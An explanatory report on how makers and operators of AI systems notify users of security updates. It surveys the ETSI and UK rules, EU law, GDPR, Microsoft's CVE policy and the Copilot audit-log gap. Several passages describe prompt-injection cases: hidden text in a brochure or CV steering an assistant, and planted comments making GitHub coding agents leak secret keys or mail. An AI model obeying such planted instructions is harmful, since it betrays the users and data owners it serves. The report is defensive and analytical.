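# Notifying Users of Security Updates to AI Systems

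## What counts as a security update to an AI system, and who needs to know

A security update to an AI system is any change its maker or operator makes to close or reduce a security weakness. An update to ordinary software usually means a new version of a program, but a company that learns of an attack on a chatbot, or on an agent that browses the web for someone, can respond in several ways. It can retrain the model, reword the instructions the model receives, add a filter or switch off a feature. Some of these changes alter what the system does for people who rely on it, and some follow an attack that may already have reached those people's data. Notifying users means telling them about such changes and about anything they need to do as a result.

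### The parts of a deployed system

The core of an AI system is the model, a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets their values, and further training changes them. Before the user's first message, the model receives standing instructions called a system prompt, such as "answer only questions about our products". An engineer can rewrite the system prompt without changing the weights. Classifiers, which are usually smaller models, check what the user sends and what the model sends back, and block whatever looks dangerous. Classifiers, written rules and the refusals the model learned in training make up the guardrails, which limit what the system will accept, say or do.

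Many services run several models and use routing software to pick one for each request, so an operator can respond to an attack by sending risky requests to a more cautious model. Connected tools let the model take actions such as searching the web, opening a mailbox or running code. The last part is the app itself, which includes upload buttons and requests for confirmation.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), named for changes that providers do not disclose, divides changes to AI systems into three layers. The model layer includes the weights. The system layer includes prompts, classifiers, routing, tools and less obvious settings, such as how much computation the system may spend on an answer. The surface layer covers differences between products, such as a company's chatbot and the version it sells to programmers. Abraham and Bucknall observe that governance frameworks concentrate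 on the model layer, while many of the changes after release happen in the system layer. This makes security updates hard to follow, because a model's version number doesn't show whether the provider has rewritten the system prompt or made a filter stricter.

A single update can also change several parts of an AI system. In December 2025, OpenAI described a recent security update to the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser. According to ITPro, the company gave the agent a newly trained model and updated the safeguards around it.

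### Prompt injection and data exfiltration

Much of the security work on AI agents responds to attacks that hide instructions in the text an agent reads. In a harmless example, an office worker asks an assistant to summarise a supplier's brochure. Someone at the supplier has added a line, in white letters on a white page, telling the assistant to finish the summary by recommending this supplier. The worker cannot see the line, but the software passes it to the model with the rest of the text, and the summary ends with a recommendation that nobody in the office asked for.

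This attack is called prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a similar example, in which hidden text in a CV tells a recruiter's software to approve the candidate. It compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases in which an intruder types a command into a box meant for data. Engineers can reliably prevent SQL injection because database software can keep commands and data apart. A language model receives the worker's request and the supplier's brochure as one run of text, and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all of it. Developers can mark the brochure as "data" and train the model to give it less authority, which helps, but the model still has no built-in separation between the two. David C concludes that prompt injection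 may never have a complete cure, and that designers should limit how much damage a successful attack can do.

The damage a hidden instruction can do depends mostly on the assistant's tools. If the assistant can only write summaries, the worst result is a bad summary. If it can also open a worker's mailbox and contact outside addresses, the instruction could direct it to collect private information and send it to an outsider without authorisation, which is called data exfiltration. The worker may not notice, since the summary can still look normal, and would then depend on someone else to tell them that the weakness existed.

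An update to any one defence against prompt injection lowers the odds of a successful attack but rarely removes the weakness. After researchers showed that a few words in a Google Doc could steer the Atlas agent, Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's view that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The International AI Safety Report's November 2025 update found that attacks were succeeding less often over time, but that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Developers therefore use several layers of defence. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, a page for ordinary users, lists model training, automated monitoring, link checks and requests for confirmation among the company's layers. To call prompt injection "fixed" in a notice is probably an overstatement, even where the company has blocked the particular route that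 a researcher reported.

The term "security" is also loosely defined. In a guide to implementing its AI security requirements, the European standards body ETSI counts better protection against hallucinations (plausible but false statements) and bias among the security-relevant updates that companies should announce to users, though both problems can occur without an attacker. Security teams use the term more narrowly, for changes that make an attack harder or less harmful. But the same retraining run may both reduce hallucinations or bias and strengthen defenses against attacks, and an outsider often can't tell which purpose prompted it.

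### Where the fix takes effect

With an ordinary patch, the supplier publishes a new version and the customer installs it on their own machine. The customer can see that the version number has changed, can put off the update, and can usually look up the reason for it. The supplier can hardly avoid notifying customers, because the fix does nothing until somebody installs it.

Most people use AI systems that run on the provider's computers. The provider fixes these systems by changing the classifier or swapping the model, and every customer gets the new behaviour immediately, with nothing to install and often no visible change. With this kind of fix, called a server-side fix, nobody stays exposed because they forgot to update, but customers also no longer learn about the weakness by having to install an update. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) describes the view, which long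 prevailed among cloud companies, that customers with no update to install needed no further information to stay secure. Microsoft gave up that position for critical flaws in its cloud services in 2024.

Some products, such as AI browsers, run on the customer's computer but rely on a model on the provider's servers. Fixing one weakness may therefore require both a program update that the customer sees and a model update that they don't.

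Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the maker cannot recall or change those copies. The maker can publish a better version, but the old copies keep working as before, and whoever runs one can remove any filters that came with it. Some users cannot move to the new version because their other software depends on the old one. For them, ETSI's guide suggests that the developer recommend protective measures, such as running the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do less harm. Unless people running old copies hear about the problem, they won't know to take these measures, and the new release will protect only those who happen to find it.

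### Developer, operator and end-user

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, divides responsibility among several groups, three of which matter most for notices. Developers create or adapt an AI model or system. System operators deploy it and may also maintain it. End-users use it, whether as employees or consumers.

One company can hold two of these roles. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs ChatGPT, so it is both developer and operator for that product's users. When it sells another company access to the same models through an API (a connection that lets one program call another), OpenAI is the developer and the customer is the operator, though the customer may also count as a developer if it adapts the system. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), on which the ETSI standard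 builds, includes a table of common cases to help firms identify their roles. According to the table, a software vendor is likely to be both developer and operator if it creates AI in-house and runs it in its own infrastructure, but only an operator if it runs somebody else's AI. The table lists only the developer role for an organisation that creates an AI system for in-house use, although under the code's definitions such an organisation would normally be an operator as well.

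An example shows why the roles matter. A developer sells access to its model, and a software company has used that model to build the document-summarising assistant that the office worker uses. The developer learns of the trick with hidden text, retrains the model to ignore more of it, and adds a classifier that rejects suspicious documents. The developer knows what the weakness was and when the change took effect, but it probably does not know that the software company's customers upload many tenancy agreements, which are full of sentences that look like orders, or that the classifier now rejects some of them.

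The software company can discover this by testing if it hears about the change. Otherwise, it learns from complaints. It also knows which of its features gave the assistant access to mailboxes, and so which customers risked more than a bad summary. The worker is best placed to say whether a strange summary appeared last month and which documents came from strangers.

Each of them needs a different message, and the developer's technical note would be of little use to the worker. Under the ETSI standard, developers notify operators of security updates and operators inform end-users. The software company in the middle is the weak point. The worker has no contract with the model's developer and may never have heard of it, so if the software company passes nothing on, the news doesn't reach the worker.

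### The kinds of notice

Companies have several established ways of passing such news on, and each suits a different reader.

| Notice | Usual reader | What the reader wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| Changelog entry or release note | Programmers and others who follow the product | What changed, and on what date? |
| Security advisory | Security staff | Does this weakness affect us, how serious is it, and what should we do? |
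| In-product message | The person using the app | Why does this work differently today, and do I have to do anything? |
| Administrator message | IT staff who manage the product for an organisation | Which of our users and settings does this affect? |
| Personal-data breach notice | People whose data an outsider may have obtained | What did they get, and how can I protect myself? |
| Report to a regulator | A public authority | What happened, how many people did it affect, and what has the company done about it? |

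For a model that a company sells through an API, ETSI's guide suggests a changelog or a dedicated update page, and emails to customers about security patches. For an open-access model, it suggests release notes in the repository and a post to the mailing list. If a company switches off an internal chatbot's email function after a prompt-injection attack, the guide suggests notifying the staff who use the chatbot and explaining the change.

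The first four kinds of notice concern the product, while a breach notice concerns the data, and either can be sent without the other. If the software company closes the hidden-text weakness before anyone exploits it, there is an update to announce but no breach. If an attacker got into the worker's mailbox, the company may owe a notice to people who have never used the assistant, such as the customers whose letters were in it. It could notify all of them without explaining what it has changed in the product. The UK government's code reminds everyone in the chain that handling personal data may bring separate duties under data protection law.

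Security advisories usually carry a CVE number. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, an international catalogue that gives each publicly disclosed software weakness its own identifier, so that suppliers, researchers and customers' scanning tools can all refer to the same flaw. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), authorised organisations, many of them software suppliers, assign the numbers and publish the records. A record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, and must give the type or cause of the weakness where the organisation can determine it. It should also identify the versions that contain a fix. It does not indicate how urgent the flaw is. Ray Carney of the security company Tenable said at a CVE Program forum in July (CVE Program, 2026) that a record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but not whether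 an organisation should deal with it first.

AI systems fit this catalogue unevenly. The rules in force since August 2026 forbid refusing to assign a number solely because the technology is AI or runs in the cloud. They also advise against treating a bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection method as a vulnerability, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. The rules do not mention AI guardrails, but a classifier that catches most malicious documents and misses some looks very much like such a method. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, goes further, arguing that models fall outside the scope of CVE, with a possible exception for models deliberately sabotaged during training. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* record a milder judgement from its AI working group, that most issues arise in the applications built on models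 rather than in the models.

In the brochure case, a flaw in how the app handles uploaded files or mailbox access could well get a CVE number. The retrained model and the new classifier probably would not, even though they caused the assistant to start rejecting tenancy agreements. A security team that watched only the CVE catalogue would miss those changes.

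## Who is required to tell users, and when

The rules that deal most directly with security updates to AI systems are voluntary. Binding laws mostly cover related events, such as an ongoing attack or a leak of personal data, and apply to an update only when it accompanies one of those events. A company may therefore be required to warn users promptly about one update but have no duty to tell them about another that disrupts their work far more.

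### What the ETSI standard asks for

The plainest rule is provision 5.3.1-2.2 of ETSI's standard EN 304 223, under which operators "shall proactively inform End-users of any security relevant updates" and explain them clearly and accessibly. Because the rule covers "any" such update, however small, it applies to a stricter filter as well as a new model. But it sets no deadline and does not specify what the explanation must contain or which channel operators must use.

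Provision 5.2.3-4 also requires an operator to tell end-users that it intends to update a model before it does so. This applies to every model update, whatever its purpose, with no exception for emergencies. An operator that discovers an attack and wants to replace the model within the hour has to notify users first or breach the provision. The provision sets no minimum notice period, so a message sent five minutes before the update would probably satisfy the wording, though it would give users little time to prepare.

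Whether an operator must announce a fix in advance also depends on how it makes the fix. If it protects the document assistant by moving to a retrained model, it has to announce the move beforehand. Rewriting the system prompt may change the behaviour users see in the same way and give similar protection, but the model is unchanged, so the operator only has to inform users at some point.

Operators often can't give advance notice unless the developer warns them. Provision 5.4.1-1 requires developers to provide security updates where possible and to notify operators of them, but not before an update takes effect. Provision 5.4.1-3 would help, because it has developers support operators in evaluating and responding to model changes, for example through preview access and versioned APIs. With a versioned API, the customer's software specifies which version of the model to use, so the customer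 can test a new one before switching. But this provision is only a recommendation, since it uses "should" rather than "shall", the standard's word for a requirement. A developer could therefore replace a model overnight, email its customers in the morning and still meet the requirement to notify them, while any operator that uses that model would be unable to meet its own.

Under provision 5.1.3-2, developers have to tell operators about threats they cannot resolve, so that operators can work out how an attacker might use them. Operators then have to pass the information on to end-users. The message should describe the risk and its possible impact and recommend what to do about it. Prompt injection fits this provision well if David C is right that it may never be fully fixed. The operator of the document assistant would then have to warn its users about hidden instructions even if it had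 changed nothing. Repeating the warning with each announcement of a new defence would also help, since a user who saw only the announcement could reasonably think the problem was over.

Provision 5.3.1-3 recommends that developers and operators support end-users and "affected entities", who may never have used the system, during and after a security incident. It also recommends that they agree on the process in contracts with end-users. The customers whose letters were in the office worker's mailbox have no such contract, so for them this support is only recommended.

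### Who has to follow a voluntary standard

EN 304 223 does not by itself require any company to follow it. ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standards. Those deadlines apply only to those bodies. The UK government's code, which has nearly the same provisions, defines "shall" as a requirement "for the voluntary Code", so a company that has not signed up can breach a "shall" without legal consequence under the code.

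A contract can make the notice provisions binding on a supplier. The standard requires developers and operators to do due diligence on external providers, and recommends that they make sure those providers follow the standard. A hospital that buys a chatbot could write the notice provisions into its contract, but a consumer who accepts an app's standard terms lacks that bargaining power. ETSI has also published a separate specification for assessing conformance, which customers can use to check a supplier's claim that it meets the standard.

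Neither document is meant for academics who build AI systems purely for research, and the UK code probably does not cover firms that sell models or components without developing or deploying them. Such a firm could receive a developer's notice and not pass it on.

### Four examples from the UK guide

The UK government commissioned Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the IT company Kainos, to write a guide showing how organisations could meet its code. *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* applies each provision to four kinds of organisation: one that builds a chatbot on another company's model, one that runs a fraud detector, one that sells access to its own large language model, and a small one that releases a model openly. It was written as the basis for ETSI's own guide, and the two share many examples.

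The most practical example is a company's hiring chatbot that accepts Word files until a security patch restricts it to PDFs, because Word files allow certain kinds of attack. Sotiropoulos says the company should notify the staff who use the chatbot, explain how the patch makes the system more resilient, and point out any change to its features. A recruiter who reads the notice will know to ask for a PDF. The example covers only internal users, but a job applicant whose Word file fails would need the same information.

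Users of the fraud detector can do much less with their notice. The update protects against evasion attacks, in which a fraudster disguises a transaction so that the model takes it for an ordinary one. The company explains that the system now detects more malicious patterns and misses fewer frauds. It does not say whether the new version also stops more legitimate payments, which is probably the first thing a bank would ask. The guide addresses that subject only under incident support, where it suggests having experts ready to explain a surge of wrong fraud predictions and help customers adjust their thresholds.

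The guide also suggests that this company, which sells a model through an API, email customers about forthcoming updates. This is one of the few examples in which the notice clearly comes before the change. The emails fit the word "proactively" better than the suggested changelog, which reaches only the people who look at it. The company also runs a quarterly beta programme so that customers can evaluate changes before they upgrade. That would work for a planned release, but a fix for an attack already under way couldn't wait for the next quarter.

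The small organisation posts updates on community forums about once a month and adds an accessible summary page to its release notes. It gives early versions, with instructions for hosting and evaluating them, to vetted testers who sign confidentiality agreements. The agreements keep details of an unfinished fix from spreading, but they also make everyone else who runs the model wait for the public release.

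Sotiropoulos's guide is much more specific about format than about timing. Its examples repeatedly call for an accessible PDF or a page that meets the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, and it recommends alerts that work with screen readers, but it gives no number of hours or days for any notice to users. Its examples for systems that cannot be updated focus on technical measures. The chatbot company adds logging and limits the rate of requests, the fraud company isolates an old system from the rest of its network, and the model provider filters requests. Only the open-model example includes advice to customers, although the code's provision on unresolved threats would require all four to tell their users.

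### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is the binding law closest to this subject. It covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connect to a device or network, that companies supply commercially in the EU. Most of the act applies from 11 December 2027, but Article 14, which contains a duty to inform users, has applied since 11 September 2026. The new reporting duties extend to older products still on the market, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a page from NCSC Ireland, the Irish government's cybersecurity centre.

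Under Article 14(8), once a manufacturer becomes aware of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, it must tell the affected users and, where appropriate, all users. Where necessary, it must also tell them what they can do to limit the damage. Where appropriate, it must provide this information in a form that security software can read automatically. A vulnerability is actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor is using it. An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions, or if it could let malicious code into the product or a user's systems.

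The attack therefore triggers the duty to tell users, so a manufacturer may have to notify them before it has a fix. If it repairs a flaw that nobody has exploited, and no severe incident has occurred, Article 14(8) does not require it to notify them.

The European Union's act sets exact deadlines for manufacturers to report to authorities, but none for informing users. Manufacturers must send an early warning to the national incident-response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, or a month after the fuller notification for a severe incident. The act mentions timing for users only when it says that if the manufacturer does not inform them in a "timely manner", the national team may do so itself if it considers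 this proportionate and necessary. Article 17 also lets the team inform the public about a severe incident, or require the manufacturer to do so, when public awareness would help contain it or disclosure is otherwise in the public interest.

Under Article 17, reporting to the authorities does not by itself increase a manufacturer's liability, but the clause that provides this protection does not list notices to users. A cautious legal department might therefore report to the authorities quickly but delay writing to customers. The duty is less than three months old, so it is too early to know whether companies do this.

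According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance*, the Commission's July 2026 guidance does not require manufacturers to report exploitation they knew about before 11 September 2026. They have to report a flaw in someone else's component only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. The reporting duties continue after a product's support period ends, although the duty to repair it does not. Users of an abandoned AI app could therefore receive a warning without a patch, in which case the most useful advice might be to uninstall the app.

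From 11 December 2027, Annex I of the act will close much of the gap for flaws that nobody has exploited. Once a security update is available, manufacturers will have to publish a description of each vulnerability it fixes, including its severity and impact, the products affected and clear help for users. They will also have to include advisory messages with updates, explaining any action users may need to take. In justified cases, they may delay publication until users have had a chance to apply the patch.

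Some of these requirements will be hard to apply to AI systems. The annex requires manufacturers to provide security updates separately from new functions where technically feasible. This often won't be feasible for a retrained model, because one training run can change both security and functions, and a customer cannot install only half of the result. The act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. On its face, this includes susceptibility to prompt injection, which the CVE rules might leave out. The annex also requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, where the product's risk assessment makes this applicable. Read strictly, these two provisions would keep almost every AI agent off the market, so regulators will probably interpret them more narrowly.

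### Online services and open models

The act's largest limit for AI is that it usually excludes software that runs on the provider's machines and that users only access remotely. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's account of the Commission's guidance, explains that a covered product has to reach the user in a form they can operate on their own side. Addleshaw Goddard contrasts an app installed on a phone, which the act covers, with a web application that people reach only through a browser, which it generally does not cover. The act also covers installed browser extensions. The guidance is not legally binding, but it shows how the Commission reads the law.

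Many AI assistants are available both as an installed app and through a web page. The phone app is a product under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, and so is the remote processing the app needs to work, provided the manufacturer designed it or had it designed. A model on the manufacturer's own servers seems to qualify. If attackers exploit a weakness in that model to steal data, the company has to inform affected users of the app, but Article 14(8) gives no such right to people who used the same model through a web page. A company would probably write to both groups anyway. An AI browser such as ChatGPT Atlas is covered because people install it.

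The duty to notify changes again when the model belongs to another company. The act excludes cloud services that someone else designed outside the product manufacturer's responsibility. If the software company in the earlier example sells its document assistant as an installed program, it must notify its users when attackers exploit that program. The developer of the hosted model behind it probably has no duty to notify them under this act, although it may know most about the weakness.

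For cloud services, the act refers to a different law, Directive 2022/2555 (NIS2), which covers providers of medium size and above. Article 23 requires them to notify customers, where appropriate, of significant incidents likely to disrupt the service, and to tell customers at risk from a significant threat what they can do about it. A large online service therefore has some duty to inform its users, but only when there is a serious incident or threat.

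Openly released models may be exempt from most of the Cyber Resilience Act. Orrick explains that open-source software supplied free of charge does not normally count as placed on the market, unless its maker earns money from it in some other way. Offering paid support as a separate option does not by itself count as earning money in this sense. The small organisation in the UK guide, which releases its model openly and sells support agreements, would therefore probably have none of a manufacturer's duties.

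Lighter rules apply to "open-source software stewards", organisations that give sustained support to open-source projects intended for commercial use. Under Article 14(8), stewards must inform users only about severe incidents affecting the systems they provide for developing the software, such as a break-in at a server that hosts the code. If attackers exploit a flaw in the released software, a steward involved in its development must report this to the authorities but doesn't have to inform users. Many open-weight models may not qualify as open source under the act, whose definition requires openly shared source code and a licence to use, modify and redistribute it freely.

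### The AI Act

Under Article 20 of the EU's AI Act, a company that supplies a high-risk AI system (the provider) must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it if the company has reason to think it does not conform to the act. The provider must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, the organisations that deploy the system (the deployers). According to ETSI's table of roles, "system operators" can be deployers under the AI Act, and can become providers if they change the system.

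The AI Act classes software that screens job applicants as high-risk and requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity. If a line of hidden text in a CV could reliably make the software approve an applicant, Article 20 might require the supplier to fix the product and tell every employer using it. It would not require the supplier to tell individual recruiters or the applicants who lost out to the doctored CV. An assistant that summarises brochures would not normally be high-risk, so Article 20 would not apply to it.

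None of these duties apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, which include hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into other regulated products.

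### Leaks of personal data, and US law

Article 34 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers anyone whose data has leaked, whether or not they use the product. If a breach is likely to put their rights and freedoms at high risk, the organisation responsible for the data must tell them without undue delay. It must describe in plain language what happened, the likely consequences and the measures it has taken or proposes, and give a contact for questions. UK law has an equivalent rule.

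The organisation need not contact people individually if encryption made the data unreadable to the outsider, or if steps it has since taken mean the high risk is no longer likely. Repairing the AI system would rarely be enough for the second exception, since retraining a model doesn't recover letters that an attacker has already copied. If individual messages would take disproportionate effort, the organisation can make a public announcement instead.

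The duty falls on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For the worker's mailbox this is probably the employer. The company that supplies the assistant would normally be a "processor", which has to tell the controller about a breach. The controller then has to inform the people affected. The model's developer may therefore tell the software company, which tells the employer, and only then does the employer tell a customer whose letter leaked.

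US law also distinguishes between data and product. All fifty states have breach laws that require businesses to notify people when an outsider obtains certain kinds of personal information, typically a name together with something like a Social Security or bank account number. Federal rules require notice in particular sectors, including health care. These laws give users a right to hear about some leaks, but they don't cover changes to a model or its guardrails. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, directly addresses AI incidents. As enacted, it requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but not to users, and it defines those incidents as far more serious than an ordinary prompt-injection attack.

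### The rules applied to three cases

Suppose the software company offers its document assistant in the EU as an installed program that can read and send email. In the first case, a brochure contains hidden instructions telling the assistant to forward private letters, but a safeguard stops the email before it leaves. In the second, the letters reach the attacker. In the third, there has been no attack, but the company makes its document classifier stricter as a precaution, and the assistant starts to reject tenancy agreements.

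| Rule | Attack blocked, no data lost | Confirmed leak | Guardrail tightened as a precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI standard and UK code (voluntary) | Notice of any resulting update | Notice of the update; support recommended | Notice of the update |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14(8) | Possibly | Yes | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Annex I (from December 2027) | Yes, if an update fixes a vulnerability | Yes, once an update is available | Only if the change fixes a vulnerability |
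| AI Act, Article 20 (from December 2027) | No, unless the system is high-risk and fails to conform | Same | Same |
| GDPR, Article 34 | No | Yes, if the risk to people is high | No |
| US state breach laws (if US residents' data is involved) | Generally no | Depends on the data | No |

How to classify the blocked attack depends partly on where it was stopped. If a filter rejected the brochure before the model read it, the attacker exploited nothing and Article 14(8) should not apply. If the model obeyed the hidden text and only a final check stopped the email, the attacker exploited a weakness in the model, even though no data left. The incident might also count as severe, because the definition includes events "capable of" harming the protection of important data. However, a manufacturer could argue that the product as a whole worked as designed. The law firms' summaries of the Commission's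 guidance do not address layered AI defences, so for now companies will have to make this judgement themselves.

The leak triggers several duties at once, and they protect different people. The software company must notify users of the program under the European Union's act, while the employer may have to notify the people named in the letters under the GDPR. Addleshaw Goddard advises companies to align their reporting procedures so that they do not send inconsistent notifications about the same event. If the assistant had run only in a browser, the software company's duty under the act would usually not apply, leaving only duties under the GDPR and possibly NIS2.

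No binding rule in the table currently requires a notice about the stricter classifier. Annex I may change this for installed products in December 2027, but a company could argue that it had only adjusted a filter and had not fixed a particular vulnerability. Consumer law might help if the change removed a feature someone had paid for. Otherwise, the worker with the rejected tenancy agreements will get an explanation only if the software company follows the voluntary standard, has promised notice in a contract, or decides to explain anyway.

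## Fixes made on the provider's servers: does "no action needed" mean no notice?

ETSI's standard makes no exception for fixes on the provider's own servers, but the standard is voluntary, and a provider can reasonably argue that it doesn't need to notify anyone of such fixes. Security notices exist to get people to do something, and these fixes reach every customer at once, with nothing to install.

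This argument is partly right. No customer stays exposed because they failed to install an update, and cloud services change so often that customers would soon start deleting a company's emails if it sent one about every small repair. But the argument is based on the assumptions that installing the fix is the only thing a customer might need to do and that the fix reaches everyone. The second isn't always true of AI agents that run partly on the customer's own settings.

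### How Microsoft's policy changed

Microsoft set out this reasoning in a July 2022 blog post from its Security Response Center (MSRC), the team that handles reports of security flaws. The company wrote that a flaw repaired in the cloud is "fixed for every user at once" and usually requires nothing from customers. Microsoft therefore gave a cloud flaw a CVE number only when it wanted customers, or the industry, to do something specific. Similarly, the CVE rules of the time, as amended in 2019, allowed a number for a cloud flaw if customers or other companies had to act to resolve it.

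Under this policy, Microsoft still notified particular customers if it detected that an incident had affected them, and it tried to reach the people responsible for the affected resource. It also limited who received sensitive details, so that customers could act before the flaw became widely known. An administrator who gets a targeted message knows that it matters to them. However, the provider can only send one if it knows whom the flaw affected, and sometimes the flaw is in the records that would show this.

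In June 2024 Microsoft announced that it would issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services whether or not customers had to act. By then the CVE Program had rewritten its rules so that a supplier should disclose a flaw and give it a CVE number if it could cause significant harm, or if anyone other than the supplier needed to act or assess the risk. Microsoft emphasized the "or", which meant that a serious flaw should get a number even if customers had nothing to do. The company also argued that openness about repaired flaws would help it and its partners learn from them, a reason for notice that doesn't depend on customers needing to act. heise's *AI assistant*, an article from the German technology news site, suggests the change was less voluntary, because attackers, presumably Chinese, had stolen a master key for Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

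The records for these cloud flaws carry a tag meaning that the flaw exists only in a hosted service and customers don't need to do anything. Microsoft also added a column to its public list of flaws to show whether customers have to act, and a matching note for software that reads the list automatically. It added these because some customers would not want to spend time on flaws they didn't have to act on. A security team can now hide all such flaws with a single filter.

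The filter is useful as long as "no action" means the customer has nothing to do. But a yes-or-no column can't show both that the service is safe now and that last month's records need checking. Microsoft would have to put that in the description, and a team that had filtered out the no-action flaws wouldn't see it.

Critics have said more about the flaws that receive no record. Microsoft promises one only for flaws it rates "critical", which leaves out those rated "important", one step lower. The CVE rules recommend disclosing any flaw whose risk an outsider needs to assess, not only those with the highest rating. Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, who reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, came to argue that Microsoft should therefore assess each flaw individually instead of applying a blanket rule based on severity.

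### The gap in Copilot's audit log

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. When it opens a file for someone, it is supposed to enter the file's name in the customer's audit log, a record of who looked at what. If an employee leaves for a competitor, the company might check this log to see which documents the employee opened in their last weeks.

Korman was testing a product that relies on the log when he noticed that some entries were incomplete. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, Copilot produced the summary but the log did not show the file. An employee could use this to read confidential documents without leaving a record. Korman explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that it could also happen by chance, as it did to him.

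| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity describes the problem at the Black Hat security conference |
| 4 July 2025 | Korman finds it independently and reports it to Microsoft |
| 10 July | Copilot's behaviour changes, although Microsoft's tracking page still shows the report as "reproducing" |
| 2 August | Microsoft tells Korman that the full fix will arrive on 17 August and that he may publish from the 18th |
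| 14 August | Microsoft tells him that it has no plans to disclose the flaw |
| 17 August | Scheduled date of the full fix |
| 19 August | Korman's article appears |

Microsoft's reasons are on record only in Korman's account, which quotes the company's messages. MSRC first told him that it issues CVEs when customers need to take action to stay protected, and that Copilot would receive this fix automatically. This was the 2022 policy, which Microsoft had replaced fourteen months earlier. When Korman pointed this out, MSRC replied that it had rated the flaw "important", below its threshold for a CVE. He had not known that the flaw had been rated. Both reasons concern the CVE number and don't explain why Microsoft didn't send administrators an ordinary message. Pistachio's article gives no separate reason for that decision.

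Microsoft was right that customers didn't need to do anything to stop the flaw. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), a blog post for Microsoft administrators, describes a test after the repair. The blogger asked Copilot for a summary with no link, and the new audit record listed the files Copilot had used.

The repair did not correct the old records, which had apparently been unreliable for at least a year. A company that searched its log in September 2025 for signs that a former employee had read the client list could have found nothing and wrongly closed the matter. Korman cites health-care organisations that rely on the log to meet the security requirements of HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, and notes that lawyers use such logs as evidence. All these customers needed to know that Copilot entries from before 18 August 2025 might omit files. They had nothing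 to install, but they had reason to reopen old investigations and to stop treating a missing entry as proof that nobody had read a file.

Some of them might have been able to fill the gaps in the audit log. Office 365 IT Pros points out that Microsoft keeps other records of conversations with Copilot, including compliance records in each user's mailbox. An administrator could search these for summaries of sensitive files that the audit log doesn't mention. The search would be slow, and it might be incomplete because Microsoft seems to have changed what the mailbox records contain around the time of the fix. Administrators wouldn't attempt it unless they had heard that the log was wrong.

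A similar problem in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents, shows that a server-side fix may also stop working. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that in August 2025 the tool was not logging four kinds of administrative change. Someone with editing rights could have removed an agent's login requirement, turned off conversation logging and then questioned the agent anonymously about internal data, all without leaving the expected log entries. MSRC again rated the flaw "important". In October Datadog confirmed that the tool was logging all four kinds of change, but in November entries for two of them were missing again. Microsoft's engineers said in March 2026 that they could not reproduce the problem.

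Customers had no version number they could check to see whether the repair was in place. When a fix removes a feature, as GitHub's response to the CamoLeak attack did, users can at least see that something has changed, but a repaired log looks the same as a broken one until somebody tests it.

Customers can't recover the entries that Copilot Studio failed to make before the repair, so Datadog, which sells monitoring software, suggests looking for indirect traces from that period, such as sign-ins to the tool and records of agents created or deleted. These show who was using Copilot Studio at the time, but not whether that person removed a login requirement.

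### Coding agents on old versions

In April 2026 Aonan Guan, a security researcher, published attacks on three AI agents that work with GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. GitHub can run automated jobs when someone proposes a change or reports a bug, and many projects now use an AI agent in those jobs to review the code or sort the reports. The jobs often hold secret keys, which work like passwords between programs. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) shows that an outsider could make the agents reveal these keys by placing instructions in the text they read. Guan first found the attack in Anthropic's agent, and researchers from Johns Hopkins University then helped him confirm it on Google's and GitHub's.

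All three companies accepted the findings and paid him, but none of them issued a CVE or an advisory.

| Agent | Bounty | What the company changed | How it described the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | $100 | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation | Critical, but the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the system prompt | No public description; it accepted the report and credited the researchers |
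| Copilot Agent (GitHub, which Microsoft owns) | $500 | No specific fix announced; it was exploring further restrictions | A known limitation of the design |

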